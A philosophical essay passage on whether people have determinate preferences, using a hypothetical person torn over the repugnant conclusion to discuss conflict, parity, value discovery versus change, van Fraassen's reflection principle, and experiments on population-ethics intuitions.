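The paper calls this specification uncertainty and makes it the only source of randomness in the reward function. That may be a reasonable simplification for its purposes, but it leaves out the durian case and anyone who would still have no answer however long she thought. Ruth's growing doubt over two weeks does not prove that she is such a person, because a Go player can also become less sure halfway through a calculation, when she notices a threat she had missed.

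### Conflict

Ruth has now followed the argument to its end. She accepts three principles that together imply that Z is better than A, but she also judges that A is better than Z. Tom could stop at this point because the conclusion contradicted nothing he believed. Ruth can just as validly infer from her judgment that at least one of the principles is false. She has learned that she can't keep all four beliefs, but further deduction won't tell her which one to drop.

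Her choice among them affects what she prefers. If she gives up her judgement about A, she prefers Z. If she gives up benign addition or the principle about equality, she can still prefer A. If she denies transitivity, she keeps all her answers about pairs of worlds but has no obvious way to choose when all three worlds are available.

Even in a conflict like this, there may be a fact about how the person would settle it that she doesn't know yet. Ruth, for example, might drop benign addition as soon as she pictured A+ vividly, and never miss it. Russell notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, grouped several of these failings, along with plain inconsistency, as "muddle". The word describes well how Ruth feels, but it covers both people who need information and people who have to give something up, and the two groups need very different kinds of help.

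### No determinate preference

Suppose that Ruth has all the relevant facts, has finished her reasoning, and still cannot rank A and Z. Philosophers use a small-improvement test to check whether she is indifferent. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) describes a version by the philosopher Ruth Chang. A diner has tasted the apple pie and the lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better to her. If they tasted equally good, any small improvement to the pie's taste would make it better than the sorbet. She agrees that whipped cream improves the pie, but she still can't say that pie with cream tastes better than sorbet, so the two did not taste equally good to begin with.

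We can run the test on Ruth by raising the welfare of A's 10 billion people from 100 to 101. She readily prefers this improved A to A. If she had been indifferent between A and Z, she would now prefer the improved A to Z, just as a reward function that scores A and Z at 5 and the improved A at 5.1 must rank the improved A above Z. If she still can't rank the improved A against Z, she was not indifferent, and no function that gives each world a single number can reproduce her attitudes, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

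The test does not rule out ignorance. Russell couldn't have said whether he would like durian more than mango, even if the mango came with a squeeze of lime, though he may well have had a clear but undiscovered preference. Chang uses desserts to avoid this problem, since the diner has tasted both and nobody knows better than she does how they taste to her. Ruth has no such authority over two worlds she has never seen, so her failure to rank them shows that she lacks a determinate preference only if missing facts and unfinished reasoning have been ruled out as the cause.

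Philosophers who do set ignorance aside disagree about which explanation should replace it. One explanation is that Ruth's ranking is incomplete and doesn't compare A with Z. We could describe her with several reward functions, some ranking A above Z and others ranking Z above A, and say that she prefers one world to another only when all the functions rank it higher. They all rank the improved A above A, but they differ in where they place Z.

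Chang thinks that many supposed gaps are not gaps. If two options can't be compared, there is no basis for a reasoned choice between them, yet people facing hard choices sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, also argues that items can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, but the argument can be adapted to Ruth's worlds. Ruth immediately ranks a world of 10 billion people at welfare 0.1 below Z. Raising everyone's welfare in tiny steps until it reaches 100 turns that world into A. It seems unlikely that one tiny step could make a world that was comparable with Z incomparable with it, so A and Z should be comparable too.

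Chang calls the relation between such items parity, and the items "on a par". She concludes that a person facing a choice can have an attitude other than preferring one option, preferring the other or being indifferent. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang applies the idea to Parfit's long series of worlds. She argues that somewhere along the series there is a stretch in which each world is only on a par with the one before it, so it does not follow that Z is better than A. We may not know where that stretch begins or ends.

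Parity resembles Parfit's appeal to imprecision, and Chang compares the two in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*. Parfit keeps the three usual relations and lets them be imprecise, while Chang adds a fourth. Parity has the same limit as imprecision against Huemer's shorter argument. Ruth can use parity to resist Z, but not to go back to saying that A is better.

The main objection to parity concerns the chain of tiny steps used to argue for it. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking enough grains does, so we can't trust a long run of steps merely because each one looks harmless. Chang saw this danger and argued that her cases avoid it, but she did not persuade Elson. *Parity and Comparability* raises a further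 concern about the same argument.

In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson tries to define more precisely what it means for two things to be on a par, using only the relation "better than". If he succeeds, parity is clearer, but it looks less like a new relation and more like a pattern in the facts about which things are better than which others.

On the third reading, "prefers" is vague, as "bald" is. Ruth clearly prefers Z to 10 billion people at welfare 0.1, and she would presumably prefer 10 billion people at welfare 10,000 to Z. Between those welfare levels is a range of borderline cases, and if A falls inside it, it is neither true nor false that she prefers A to Z. Chang objects that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, leaving nothing of substance to decide. But if Ruth stipulated that her present state counts as preferring A, she would still wonder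 which world to choose. Chang calls what is left over a "resolutional remainder". A defender of vagueness could answer that Ruth keeps wondering because so much is at stake, and that we would keep wondering about baldness too if lives depended on it.

Incompleteness seems the safest of the three descriptions, since it implies only that there is a gap in Ruth's preferences and leaves the cause open. Parity would matter more if Chang is right that people can choose rationally between options on a par, because Ruth could then still choose for reasons despite her indecision.

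### Doubt about what is morally better

All four conditions concern what Ruth prefers, which is a separate question from which world is morally better. A father may know that he wants the last place at a good school to go to his daughter but be unsure whether that would be right. Similarly, Ruth could be sure that she wants A but unsure whether A is better. She could also become convinced that the total view is true without knowing whether she wants Z.

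If there is a moral truth that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, the two doubts can still be linked. Ruth may want whichever world is in fact better, in which case her moral doubt is ignorance of a fact about which world would give her what she wants. Russell describes a similar move in an endnote, where he says that being unsure what I like is formally the same as being sure that I like likable things and unsure which things are likable. He calls this a trick because it only appears to move the uncertainty out of the person and into the world.

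Suppose instead that there is no moral truth beyond people's attitudes. On one such view, every claim that one world is morally better than another is false. Ruth could be certain of this view, and so have no moral doubts left, but still not know whether she prefers A or Z. That question is about her own psychology, and it may have an answer even if neither world is morally better.

On a different view, when Ruth says "A is better", her statement is true if her own attitudes favour A. Her two doubts are then the same, and if her attitudes are indeterminate, so is the moral truth for her. If the attitudes of her whole society count instead, the doubts are separate again, because she could know her own attitudes and be wrong about everyone else's. Decision rules for moral uncertainty usually assign probabilities to moral theories, and it is not obvious what those probabilities would measure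 for someone who has not yet formed a preference.

### Treating feelings as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, argue that people do not know their own values and learn about them much as they learn about other things. They begin with ordinary remarks. Someone says that she thought she wanted something but it turned out to be nothing special, or that she spent years chasing a goal she now attributes to a social script. She is saying that she had a false belief about her own values, not just that one urge replaced another.

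Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence for beliefs about one's own values is reward, by which they loosely mean the brain's signals that something is good or bad. In their example, someone tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys the taste, and concludes that she values them. Then she learns that they are ant larvae, and her disgust lowers her estimate of how much she values them. Learning that they are healthy raises it again without any new feeling, because she already believes that she values health.

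Finally, she considers why she felt disgust. People have a built-in aversion to insects in their mouths, so she would have felt it whatever she valued. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, and she partly restores her estimate. Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet pavement is evidence of rain, but weaker evidence once you learn that the sprinkler was on.

Ruth's recoil from Z would be evidence of this sort, and so would her discomfort at leaving nearly two trillion people at a tenth of a unit. Huemer tries to explain the recoil away with his remarks about large numbers. On this account, she lacks mostly facts about herself, some of which she can learn by thinking carefully.

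One reader objected in the comments that when an experience disappoints us, we learn about the experience and not about our values. On this view, an adult who gives up a teenage ideal has changed her values, as wine changes in a barrel, rather than discovered what they always were. Another reader pointed out that people also say they used to care deeply about something and no longer do, which acknowledges a change without implying that they were mistaken before. So everyday speech gives some support to both sides.

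A third reader asked whether desires really converge on something called "our values". The answer was that people's brains model the world as though such a thing exists, and that whether it does is a separate question. This is much weaker than the claim that Ruth already has a preference to be found.

The most serious objection was that no evidence could distinguish a faulty signal from a true one. Someone who loves singing falls ill, and singing starts to feel meaningless. She can say that the illness distorted her feelings, or that she values singing only when healthy. Both fit everything she has felt, and nothing she feels later could show which is right.

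The defence was a comparison with the temperature of a gas. Even if we knew the speed of every particle, a standard statistical model would leave a little uncertainty about the temperature, yet temperature is still useful and meaningful. But for the gas, almost any reasonable starting assumption leads to nearly the same estimate, and nobody has shown that Ruth's feelings determine her values that closely. Her recoil from Z is strong evidence that she prefers A if she starts out trusting her reactions to huge populations, but it is hardly evidence at all if she starts out distrusting them, and she may then end up preferring Z.

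### Becoming less confused

What it means for Ruth to be less confused depends on which condition she is in.

| Condition | What being less confused means | What her friend would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | She predicts her own reaction more accurately | A fuller description or a new experience settles her answer, but extra time alone does not |
| Unfinished reasoning | Her answer is closer to what her commitments imply | Time or a worked argument settles her answer without new facts, and she calls the old one a mistake |
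| Conflict | She knows which commitments clash and which one she would give up | She gives firm answers that contradict each other, and seeing this does not weaken either |
| No determinate preference | She sees that there is no answer to find | With the facts and arguments in front of her she gives no firm answer, and small improvements to either world don't help |

Ruth's three sincere answers within five minutes point to conflict, because each was firm and they were jointly inconsistent. Her earlier statement that she couldn't rank the two worlds fits any row of the table. Her friend could learn more by describing a life at welfare 1 in detail, then writing out Huemer's argument line by line. If neither helps, missing facts and unfinished reasoning become less likely explanations, though nobody could be sure that Ruth had every relevant fact. He could then raise welfare in A to 101, 110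 and 200. If she firmly picks A only at 200, he has a rough measure of how wide her indecision is.

Conflict and the lack of any determinate preference are harder to tell apart, because someone torn between two commitments may eventually stop giving firm answers. It would help to watch many people who start out much like Ruth and meet the same facts and arguments in different orders. If nearly all of them drop the same principle, there was probably already a fact about how Ruth would resolve the conflict. If they drop different principles, some of them may have formed a preference they did not have before, though whether reflection can create preferences is a separate question.

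Someone with no determinate preference can still choose. Goodman reports Chang's view that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit to one option and thereby give herself a reason to choose it. Ruth might commit to A in this way and answer "A" whenever she was asked afterwards. Her answers would be consistent, but they wouldn't be evidence that she preferred A before she committed to it.

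## Whether deliberation discovers values or changes them

Suppose Ruth keeps thinking for a year, learns no new facts about either world, and then tells her friend firmly that she prefers Z. She may have found out what she valued all along, in which case she was wrong about herself when she said "A" on the first afternoon. She may have had no preference between the worlds until her thinking produced one, so her first answer had nothing to be right or wrong about. Or she may have replaced one value with another, in which case her first answer was true when she gave it.

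The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on Ruth's preferences. Suppose a friend had chosen Z for her on the first afternoon. If she later discovered a preference she already had, he would have given her what she wanted. If she replaced one of her values, he would have overruled her. If she formed a new preference, he would have had none to follow, and by prompting her to deliberate he would have helped decide what she later wanted.

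Ruth's own description of the change won't settle whether she discovered her values or changed them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, observes that many new parents say holding their baby for the first time taught them the importance of family. But someone who has replaced her values judges the old ones by the new ones, so the old ones look mistaken whether or not they were.

### What theories of value can say about the change

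Realists about value hold that one world can be better than another regardless of what anyone thinks. If Z is better, a realist can say that Ruth has come to see this, and if A is better, that a year of thinking has misled her. Either way, her preference may also have changed, just as a child who sincerely wanted to hit may stop wanting to after learning that hitting is wrong. Realists disagree about whether Ruth must want Z once she knows it is better. Some think that fully understanding that something is valuable makes a person want it, while others think she could know that Z is better and still want A.

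Pettigrew describes a kind of realism that closes this gap by treating how much a person values something as her estimate of its objective value. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band and now wants only to study particle physics. On this view, she has changed her mind about how much music and physics are objectively worth, and Ruth has changed hers about A and Z. Pettigrew rejects the view because it requires too many facts about objective value. Most people agree that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but the view also requires a fact about whether physics is more valuable than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. His objection is weaker against a realist who claims only that there is a fact about A and Z, but that realist cannot treat every change in what people want as a change of belief.

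Constructivists hold that the right answer for Ruth is whatever sound reasoning from her own standpoint leads to, and that no right answer exists apart from such reasoning. They can say that she formed her preference without calling it arbitrary, since she could have reasoned badly and reached the wrong answer. But if two equally sound lines of reasoning would have led her to prefer different worlds, constructivists would have to accept that both answers would have been right for her, or that neither would.

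On attitude-based views, what is valuable for Ruth depends on what she wants. Whether deliberation discovers or changes what is valuable for her depends on which of her wants count. If her present wants count, a new want changes what is valuable for her, and she was never mistaken. If the wants she would have after ideal reflection count, there may already be a fact on the first afternoon about what those wants are, and she could discover it. A defender of an attitude-based view can therefore accept any of the three accounts of Ruth's year.

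### A test for discovery

If Ruth's thinking uncovers a fact that was fixed before she began, her confidence about that fact should change as it would in response to evidence. Her credence in the claim that her current values favour Z over A is the probability she gives that claim. Under Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, a rational person who is certain she will later have a particular credence in a claim should have that credence now. *Van Fraassen's reflection principle* (Pruss, 2015) states a more general rule. If she is certain that she will remain rational, her credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, each weighted by its probability.

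Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a year of reflection will leave her at 0.9 and a 75 percent chance that it will leave her at 0.1. Today she should be at the average, which is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

To see why, imagine 1,000 equally likely possibilities, with her values favouring Z in 300 of them. In 250 of the possibilities, the case for Z still moves her after a year of reflection, and her values favour Z in 225 of those. In the other 750, it no longer moves her, and her values favour Z in 75. Reflecting only lets her learn which group she is in, and can't change the total of 300.

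Now suppose she is certain that an argument will raise her credence to 0.8. Her average expected later credence is then 0.8. If her current credence is still 0.30, either she is ignoring a reason she already has, or the argument will change her credence by some means other than evidence.

The best-known defence of the principle uses betting. When Ruth's probability for the claim is 0.3, she thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and she sells one. Tomorrow, when her probability is 0.8, she buys it back for 80 cents. She has lost 50 cents whether or not the claim is true. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes the general pattern as a series of bets at different times, each acceptable to the person, that together guarantee a loss. Maher (1992) argues that this defence is fallacious and that rationality does not require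 the principle, though he thinks it can be irrational to carry out a change in belief that violates it. This seems right. Ruth isn't irrational merely for predicting that a clever speaker will persuade her, though it may be irrational for her to let him persuade her.

*Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) presents a defence that involves no money. If Ruth is at 0.30 and knows that she will end at either 0.6 or 0.8, she could move to 0.6 now and be closer to whichever value she ends at.

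The principle allows large swings in what a person wants, as long as she can't predict their direction. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Effie is 20 and doesn't much mind whether she joins the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. She expects that by 30 she will be 90 percent sure of one figure or the other, and will then value a soldier's life at 8.2 or 1.8. The two outcomes are equally likely, and their average is 5, which is her current valuation. Fernando wants part of his pension to go to charity but knows that by retirement he will want his children to have it. He can predict the direction of the change, so if he is estimating a fixed objective value, he violates the principle.

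Passing the test doesn't prove that a change is a discovery. A pill that left Ruth at 0.9 with a probability of 25 percent and at 0.1 otherwise, whatever her values are, would pass, because the average is still 0.30. It would fail only if we applied the test to the combined claim that her values favour Z and that she will end at 0.9. Today she gives this claim a probability of 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.075, because the pill's effect is independent of her values. If she ends at 0.9, and knows it, she will give the claim 0.9, and otherwise she will give it 0, so her later credences average 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. With genuine evidence about her values, the two figures would match. But to apply this stricter test, Ruth must already have a view about how well her later confidence will track her values, which is much of what she wanted to find out.

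### What the test assumes

The test applies to beliefs about one fixed fact. Erik, another of Pettigrew's characters, would love a trip to a theme park now but expects not to enjoy one at ninety. His attitudes are consistent because what he enjoys now and what he will enjoy at ninety are separate facts. Ruth could likewise be certain that she prefers A today and will prefer Z next year. She would fail the test only if she treated next year's preference as evidence about what she prefers today.

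It also assumes that her later self will be thinking well. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Pettigrew imagines someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be confident he is floating in outer space, but who has no reason to believe it now.

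A person's views can drift even when she reasons well. Pettigrew supposes that the evidence about a stock market crash makes any credence from 0.44 to 0.47 reasonable. Someone who learns nothing new but moves from 0.45 to 0.46 over two hours has been reasonable throughout, although she could have predicted the move and so fails the test. Ruth's reasons may similarly permit more than one way of weighing total welfare against excellent lives. If so, she could move from one to another without correcting a mistake or making one.

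The test's most important limit is that it assumes an agent who has already worked out everything her beliefs imply. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, calls the principle intuitively plausible but open to many apparent counterexamples. Pettigrew credits Briggs with showing that it follows from the laws of probability when a person is certain that she will change her credences only by updating on a new proposition she has learned. Ruth's year of thinking gave her no such evidence. The agent the test assumes would have gained nothing from the argument about A+, the world between A and Z, because she would have seen its conclusion at the start.

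Ordinary reasoning would therefore fail the test if it were applied strictly. Someone who has to say quickly whether 1,001 is prime might give it a probability of 0.7. A minute later she divides by 7, gets 143, and lowers the probability to 0. She has discovered something, but the kind of agent the test assumes would never have given it 0.7. Spohn (2023) limits the principle to empirical claims and thinks that the formal sciences need different methods. Ruth's question is partly formal and partly empirical, because what her principles imply is a matter of logic, while which of them she would give up is a fact about her.

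A looser form of the test still seems useful to her. If she hears that an argument moves nearly everyone to 0.8, she can ask whether it would do so even if it were unsound. If it would, the fact that it persuaded other people gives her no reason to move to 0.8 herself.

How far a predicted judgement should move Ruth depends on how reliable it is. Pettigrew takes an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people with the same evidence each judge a claim. On every claim, nine of them agree and are right, and nobody can predict who will be the odd one out. Someone who is 90 percent confident learns that another person, picked at random, is only 10 percent confident. She should drop to 50 percent, since either of them could equally well be the odd one out. If the other person had agreed, she should have risen to 100 percent. Pettigrew adds a version in which the other nine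 are her own future selves. Ruth could do the same calculation if she knew how often her future selves were right, but nobody has that track record for the choice between A and Z.

### When different properties come to motivate

Ruth might also change her preference without changing any belief. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose that people rank options only by the properties that motivate them at the time. A preference can change when a property starts or stops motivating someone. Their model holds fixed an underlying ranking of combinations of properties, called the weighing relation.

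Their example is a choice of cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. If both properties motivate her, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If only sweetness motivates her, she prefers the sweet one, and she is indifferent between two sweet cakes even if one is much healthier, because only properties that motivate her can affect her preferences.

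The model fits Ruth's first two weeks. Suppose two properties can motivate her: everyone's life is excellent (true of A), and total welfare is larger (true of Z). Suppose also that she ranks having either property above having neither, but doesn't rank the two against each other. Dietrich and List mainly study complete rankings, but they say their approach allows incomplete ones.

| What motivates Ruth | What counts for A | What counts for Z | Her preference |
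|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lives only | Excellent lives | Nothing | A |
| Larger total only | Nothing | Larger total | Z |
| Both | Excellent lives | Larger total | None |

On the first afternoon she thought about the lives in A, an hour later about total welfare, and after two weeks about both. The same weighing relation produces all three of her answers.

This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because we inferred what was motivating Ruth from the answers themselves. Dietrich and List acknowledge that their model could seem able to explain anything. They reply that it makes predictions once combined with a hypothesis about which situations bring which properties to mind, or about which properties can motivate a person at the same time. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate a person at the same time, she can sort her options into at most eight grades.

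They also explain why learning can't account for every change of this kind. To treat a change as learning, we must suppose that the person had already given some probability to everything that later mattered to her, including possibilities she had never thought of. Learning also rules possibilities out for good, so it can't easily explain someone who repeatedly switches back and forth. A recovering alcoholic may stay out of a bar because he predicts that he would find wine hard to resist once inside, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything about wine there.

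Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, list the repugnant conclusion among the unfamiliar cases that bring people's preferences into conflict. They write that people often resolve such conflicts inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their company and how the issue is presented. Shifts in what motivates people would explain this well, though the research they cite concerns choices and survey answers in general. They also suggest that people's wish for consistency is a meta-preference. If so, Ruth moved towards Z partly because she wanted to be consistent, and someone who cared less about consistency might have heard the same argument and stayed with A.

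In *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), Dietrich and List assume that the deeper ranking, which they call the "fundamental preference relation", is stable, but no rule of rationality seems to require this. Ruth's later change of mind makes the assumption hard to keep. After two weeks she had both properties in view and no preference, and after a year she still has both in view but prefers Z. Unless some further property has begun to motivate her, she must now rank a larger total above excellent lives.

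She may have had that ranking all along without being able to see it, or she may have formed it during the year. If she had firmly preferred A with both properties in view, she would have replaced one ranking with another. Dietrich and List's model can therefore explain many changes in preference without a change in the underlying ranking, but where the ranking itself seems to change, the model doesn't settle whether the person discovered, formed or replaced it.

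### New experiences, aspiration and changing selves

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that both teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way and change her core preferences. Her best-known example is having a first child. Paul argues that someone deciding whether to become a parent can't imagine what it will be like for her, so she can't choose rationally by comparing how she would find life with a child and without one. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

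Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa object that a person can learn how good an experience is without knowing what it is like, by asking people who resemble her and have had it. This reply is strong if she only needs to estimate how satisfied she will be. It helps less if parenthood would change what she counts as satisfying, because satisfied parents judge by values she doesn't yet have.

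Paul's account doesn't directly cover Ruth, who had no new kind of experience and could have read the whole argument in advance. Her case is still similar because she couldn't know how she would react to the argument without thinking it through, and by then it might already have changed her. She could have asked other people where it led them, but she would have learned only how the argument affects people, not whether it improves their values.

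In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to acquire a value. Someone who wants to love classical music, but doesn't yet, might take a class and promise herself small treats for staying awake. Callard argues that this can be rational even though the student can't yet fully appreciate her reason for doing it. The student partly grasps the music's value, and her reasons are based on what she expects to understand later. She is acquiring a value she lacked, but if the music is as good as she hopes, she is also discovering something about it.

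But a recruit to a cult could say much the same. He too finds the teachings obscure, trusts that they will become clear, and later feels grateful that he persisted. To distinguish the student from the recruit, Callard needs the music to be worth loving for some reason other than that the student ends up loving it. That is easy to grant for music, but Ruth doesn't know whether Z deserves anyone's preference.

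Argument can be part of aspiration, as when a teacher explains to a student what to listen for. But Ruth wanted to know which world she preferred, and the change came as a result. She wasn't trying to become someone who cares about total welfare. She would be aspiring in Callard's sense if she decided that she ought to care more about two trillion faint pleasures and began trying to.

Pettigrew asks which values a person should use when she expects them to change. He proposes that she treat her past, present and possible future selves as a group and choose by a weighted average of what they value. Suppose Ruth now gives A a 10 and Z a 3, and expects later to give A a 4 and Z a 9. If her present self has a weight of 0.6 and her future self 0.4, A scores higher, 7.6 to 5.4. If the weights are reversed, Z scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4.

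So the answer can depend entirely on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to how to set them. A critic can also ask why Ruth should give any weight to a future self whose values she now rejects. Pettigrew answers that no single value system should govern a whole life. Ruth could never have good reason to escape her present values if only those counted, and counting only her future values would require her to welcome any change that made her easier to satisfy. He also doubts that reflection improves values that are already rational, since it is unclear whether to judge the change by the old values or the new ones.

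Pettigrew's account covers change through argument most easily of the three, because the average doesn't depend on why the selves disagree. But if Ruth's later self has simply corrected a mistake, the average still gives weight to the mistake. The method also needs each self to assign a number to each world. After two weeks of thinking, Ruth could not rank A and Z at all, and Pettigrew's last chapter leaves open how to treat selves with imprecise values.

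## Experiments on how people's judgements move when they reflect

Ruth thought about one question for a year. Psychologists and economists have studied people who think for much less time, often only a minute or two, with hundreds of people in each study. Their experiments measure which answer people give, how confident they are in it, and how well it fits their other answers. These can change independently. For example, Ruth's three answers about A, A+ and Z were firm but inconsistent.

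### Total against average welfare

The experiments closest to Ruth's question are in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine studies with 5,776 participants in all. Four of them, Studies 3a to 3d, tested whether people judge a population by its total or average welfare. American volunteers recruited online compared pairs of imaginary civilisations on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they favoured neither.

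In Study 3a, everyone in both civilisations was equally happy, but one civilisation had ten times as many people. Anyone who cared only about average happiness should therefore have been indifferent. Participants leaned slightly towards the larger civilisation, with a mean of 4.39, but their answers depended on the sizes of the populations. They clearly preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 (5.12), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). Trouble imagining large numbers could explain indifference between one billion and ten billion, but not a preference for fewer people. Some participants commented that they were worried about crowding, even though the researchers had told them to assume there would be none.

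Study 3b compared two civilisations with the same total happiness, 240,000. One had 4,000 people at happiness level 60 and the other had 6,000 at level 40. Participants strongly preferred the smaller, happier one, with a mean of 2.28. Fewer than half recognised that the totals were equal, but those who answered all the check questions correctly showed the same pattern.

Study 3c set the total against the average and also varied how people were told to think. The researchers told a random half of the participants to answer quickly and follow their first gut reaction, and the rest to think "long and hard" and not follow that reaction blindly. The smaller civilisation always had 1,000 people at level 100, for a total of 100,000. The table gives the mean answers of those who compared happy civilisations, where a higher number means an answer more favourable to the larger one.

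| Larger civilisation | Its total happiness | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 9 million | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 7 million | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 5 million | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 50 million | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 50 billion | 2.91 | 3.55 |

The people told to reflect were more favourable to the larger total in every row, by a little over half a point on average. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined these participants with others who compared unhappy civilisations (p = 0.007). But the instruction accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers, and it moved the mean across the midpoint in only one row. Even in the last row, where the larger civilisation has 500,000 times the total happiness of the smaller one,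 reflective participants preferred the smaller one.

Nobody in these studies made Ruth's comparison between lives at level 100 and lives at level 1. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably prefer the smaller population, however many lives at level 1 the larger one contained. Their results support this guess, since greater numbers did not lead most participants to prefer the larger population even when its lives were at level 50.

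Study 3d tested something close to Huemer's first premise, benign addition. One civilisation had 1,000 people at level 100, and the other had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at level 10, 50 or 90, all with lives worth living. Unlike in Huemer's version, the original people gained nothing. Averaged over the three cases, the mean was 3.33 for quick answers and 3.91 for reflective ones, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. When the extra people were at level 10, even the reflective group tended to favour the civilisation without them, with a mean of 3.39.

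The same study asked other participants about unhappy populations. They tended to prefer 1,000 people at −100 plus 1,000 more at −90 to the first thousand alone, because the second group raises the average. Reflection made no statistically significant difference to these answers, even though philosophers use cases like this to refute the average view.

The participants also answered a general question about whether it is good for new happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the current average. Those in the happy condition tended to say yes, with a mean of 4.85. But 27 percent of them agreed with the general claim and leaned the other way in the three concrete cases. They had the same sort of conflict as Ruth, though nobody pointed it out to them.

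### What the difference could mean

Studies 3c and 3d compared the views of two groups. Each participant received only one of the instructions, so the researchers did not observe anyone changing their mind. They also did not ask how confident participants were, or contact them later to see whether reflective answers lasted.

Arithmetic may explain the difference. In Study 3c, participants could read each civilisation's average happiness from the question but had to multiply to get the total. People who took their time may have been more likely to do this. Caviola and colleagues raise this possibility and warn against concluding that reflection always favours the total. If this explanation is right, the reflective group had finished a calculation and had not come to care about anything new. Study 3d counts somewhat against it, because reflection still favoured the total when the second civilisation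 contained people at two different levels of happiness and participants had to work out its average too.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the work. Reinstein, who summarised their reports, called it a strong start that needs following up. The first evaluator, Stijn Bruers, rated it highly but expected people's judgements to depend on which options are available. Someone might prefer one population to another, then reverse that preference when a third becomes possible or when they learn that their view leads to the repugnant or the sadistic conclusion. He suggested testing this with a survey that prompts people to reflect more.

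The second evaluator, who was anonymous, doubted that the answers reflected moral intuitions at all and suggested they might be "merely random behavior when forced into the utilitarian framework". The evaluator noted that many people in Study 3b got the totals wrong and that nobody has experience of choosing between populations. But the evaluator conceded that this inexperience affects every group in a study equally, so it does not undermine comparisons between groups. The evidence for an effect of reflection is therefore stronger than the evidence for any claim about which population people prefer overall.

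The evaluator also objected that an average of opposing moral positions may not describe anyone's view. This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the effect of reflection. With the extra people at 10 or −10, 40 percent of participants in Study 3d gave the most extreme answer in favour of the better average, and 7 percent gave the most extreme answer in favour of the better total. A shift of half a point in the mean could come from most people moderating their answers slightly or from a few switching sides completely.

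A person in Ruth's state after two weeks would also have had no accurate answer, because the midpoint meant "equally good" and she did not think the worlds were equally good. In an earlier study, Caviola and colleagues did offer an option for people who didn't know or thought the question made no sense, and fewer than 2 percent chose it. But that study asked about adding one person to a world, a question most people can readily answer.

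### Giving up a principle or a case

Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, studied what people do when their moral beliefs conflict. They had 543 online participants endorse general principles of population ethics and judge specific cases. Participants whose judgement contradicted a principle they had endorsed could revoke the principle, revise the judgement, or leave the conflict unresolved. The procedure is a small-scale model of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. An earlier version, Schönegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, describes the same three options with 600 participants.

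Participants were significantly more likely to revoke a principle than to change their judgement of a case, although some preferred to keep their principles. Participants who judged the cases first were less likely to endorse either of two versions of utilitarianism, but task order made no detectable difference to support for the view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

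If Ruth behaved like these participants, she would keep her judgement that A is better and give up one of Huemer's premises, which is the opposite of what Huemer recommends. The result also seems to conflict with Study 3c, where reflection moved people towards favouring the larger total, but the two experiments asked for different kinds of reflection. Participants in Study 3c thought harder about a case without being shown a principle, whereas Schoenegger and Grodeck's participants saw a principle and a case side by side and had to decide between them. So "more reflection" can refer to different processes, which need not move people in the same direction.

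This experiment measured whether people's judgements were consistent, and how people restored consistency as soon as they learned of a conflict. It did not test whether they would have kept those changes a month later. It may also have made principles look weaker than they are, because someone who ticks a sentence on a screen and revokes it minutes later may never have held it firmly. Ruth, by contrast, has long believed that more good is better than less.

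Economists have run similar experiments on choices between gambles, where people more readily change the choice. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people in a laboratory which axioms of rational choice they wanted their own decisions to follow, and gave them an incentive to answer truthfully. One standard axiom, independence, is roughly that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of the same third prize. The participants then chose between gambles, and whenever a choice broke an axiom they had selected, they could reconsider.

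Sixty percent of participants selected all six axioms, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix. Participants could also select from six control rules, and 64.5 percent selected none, so most people were not just agreeing to everything. Many then revised their lottery choices to fit the axioms, which suggests that they saw their first choices as mistakes.

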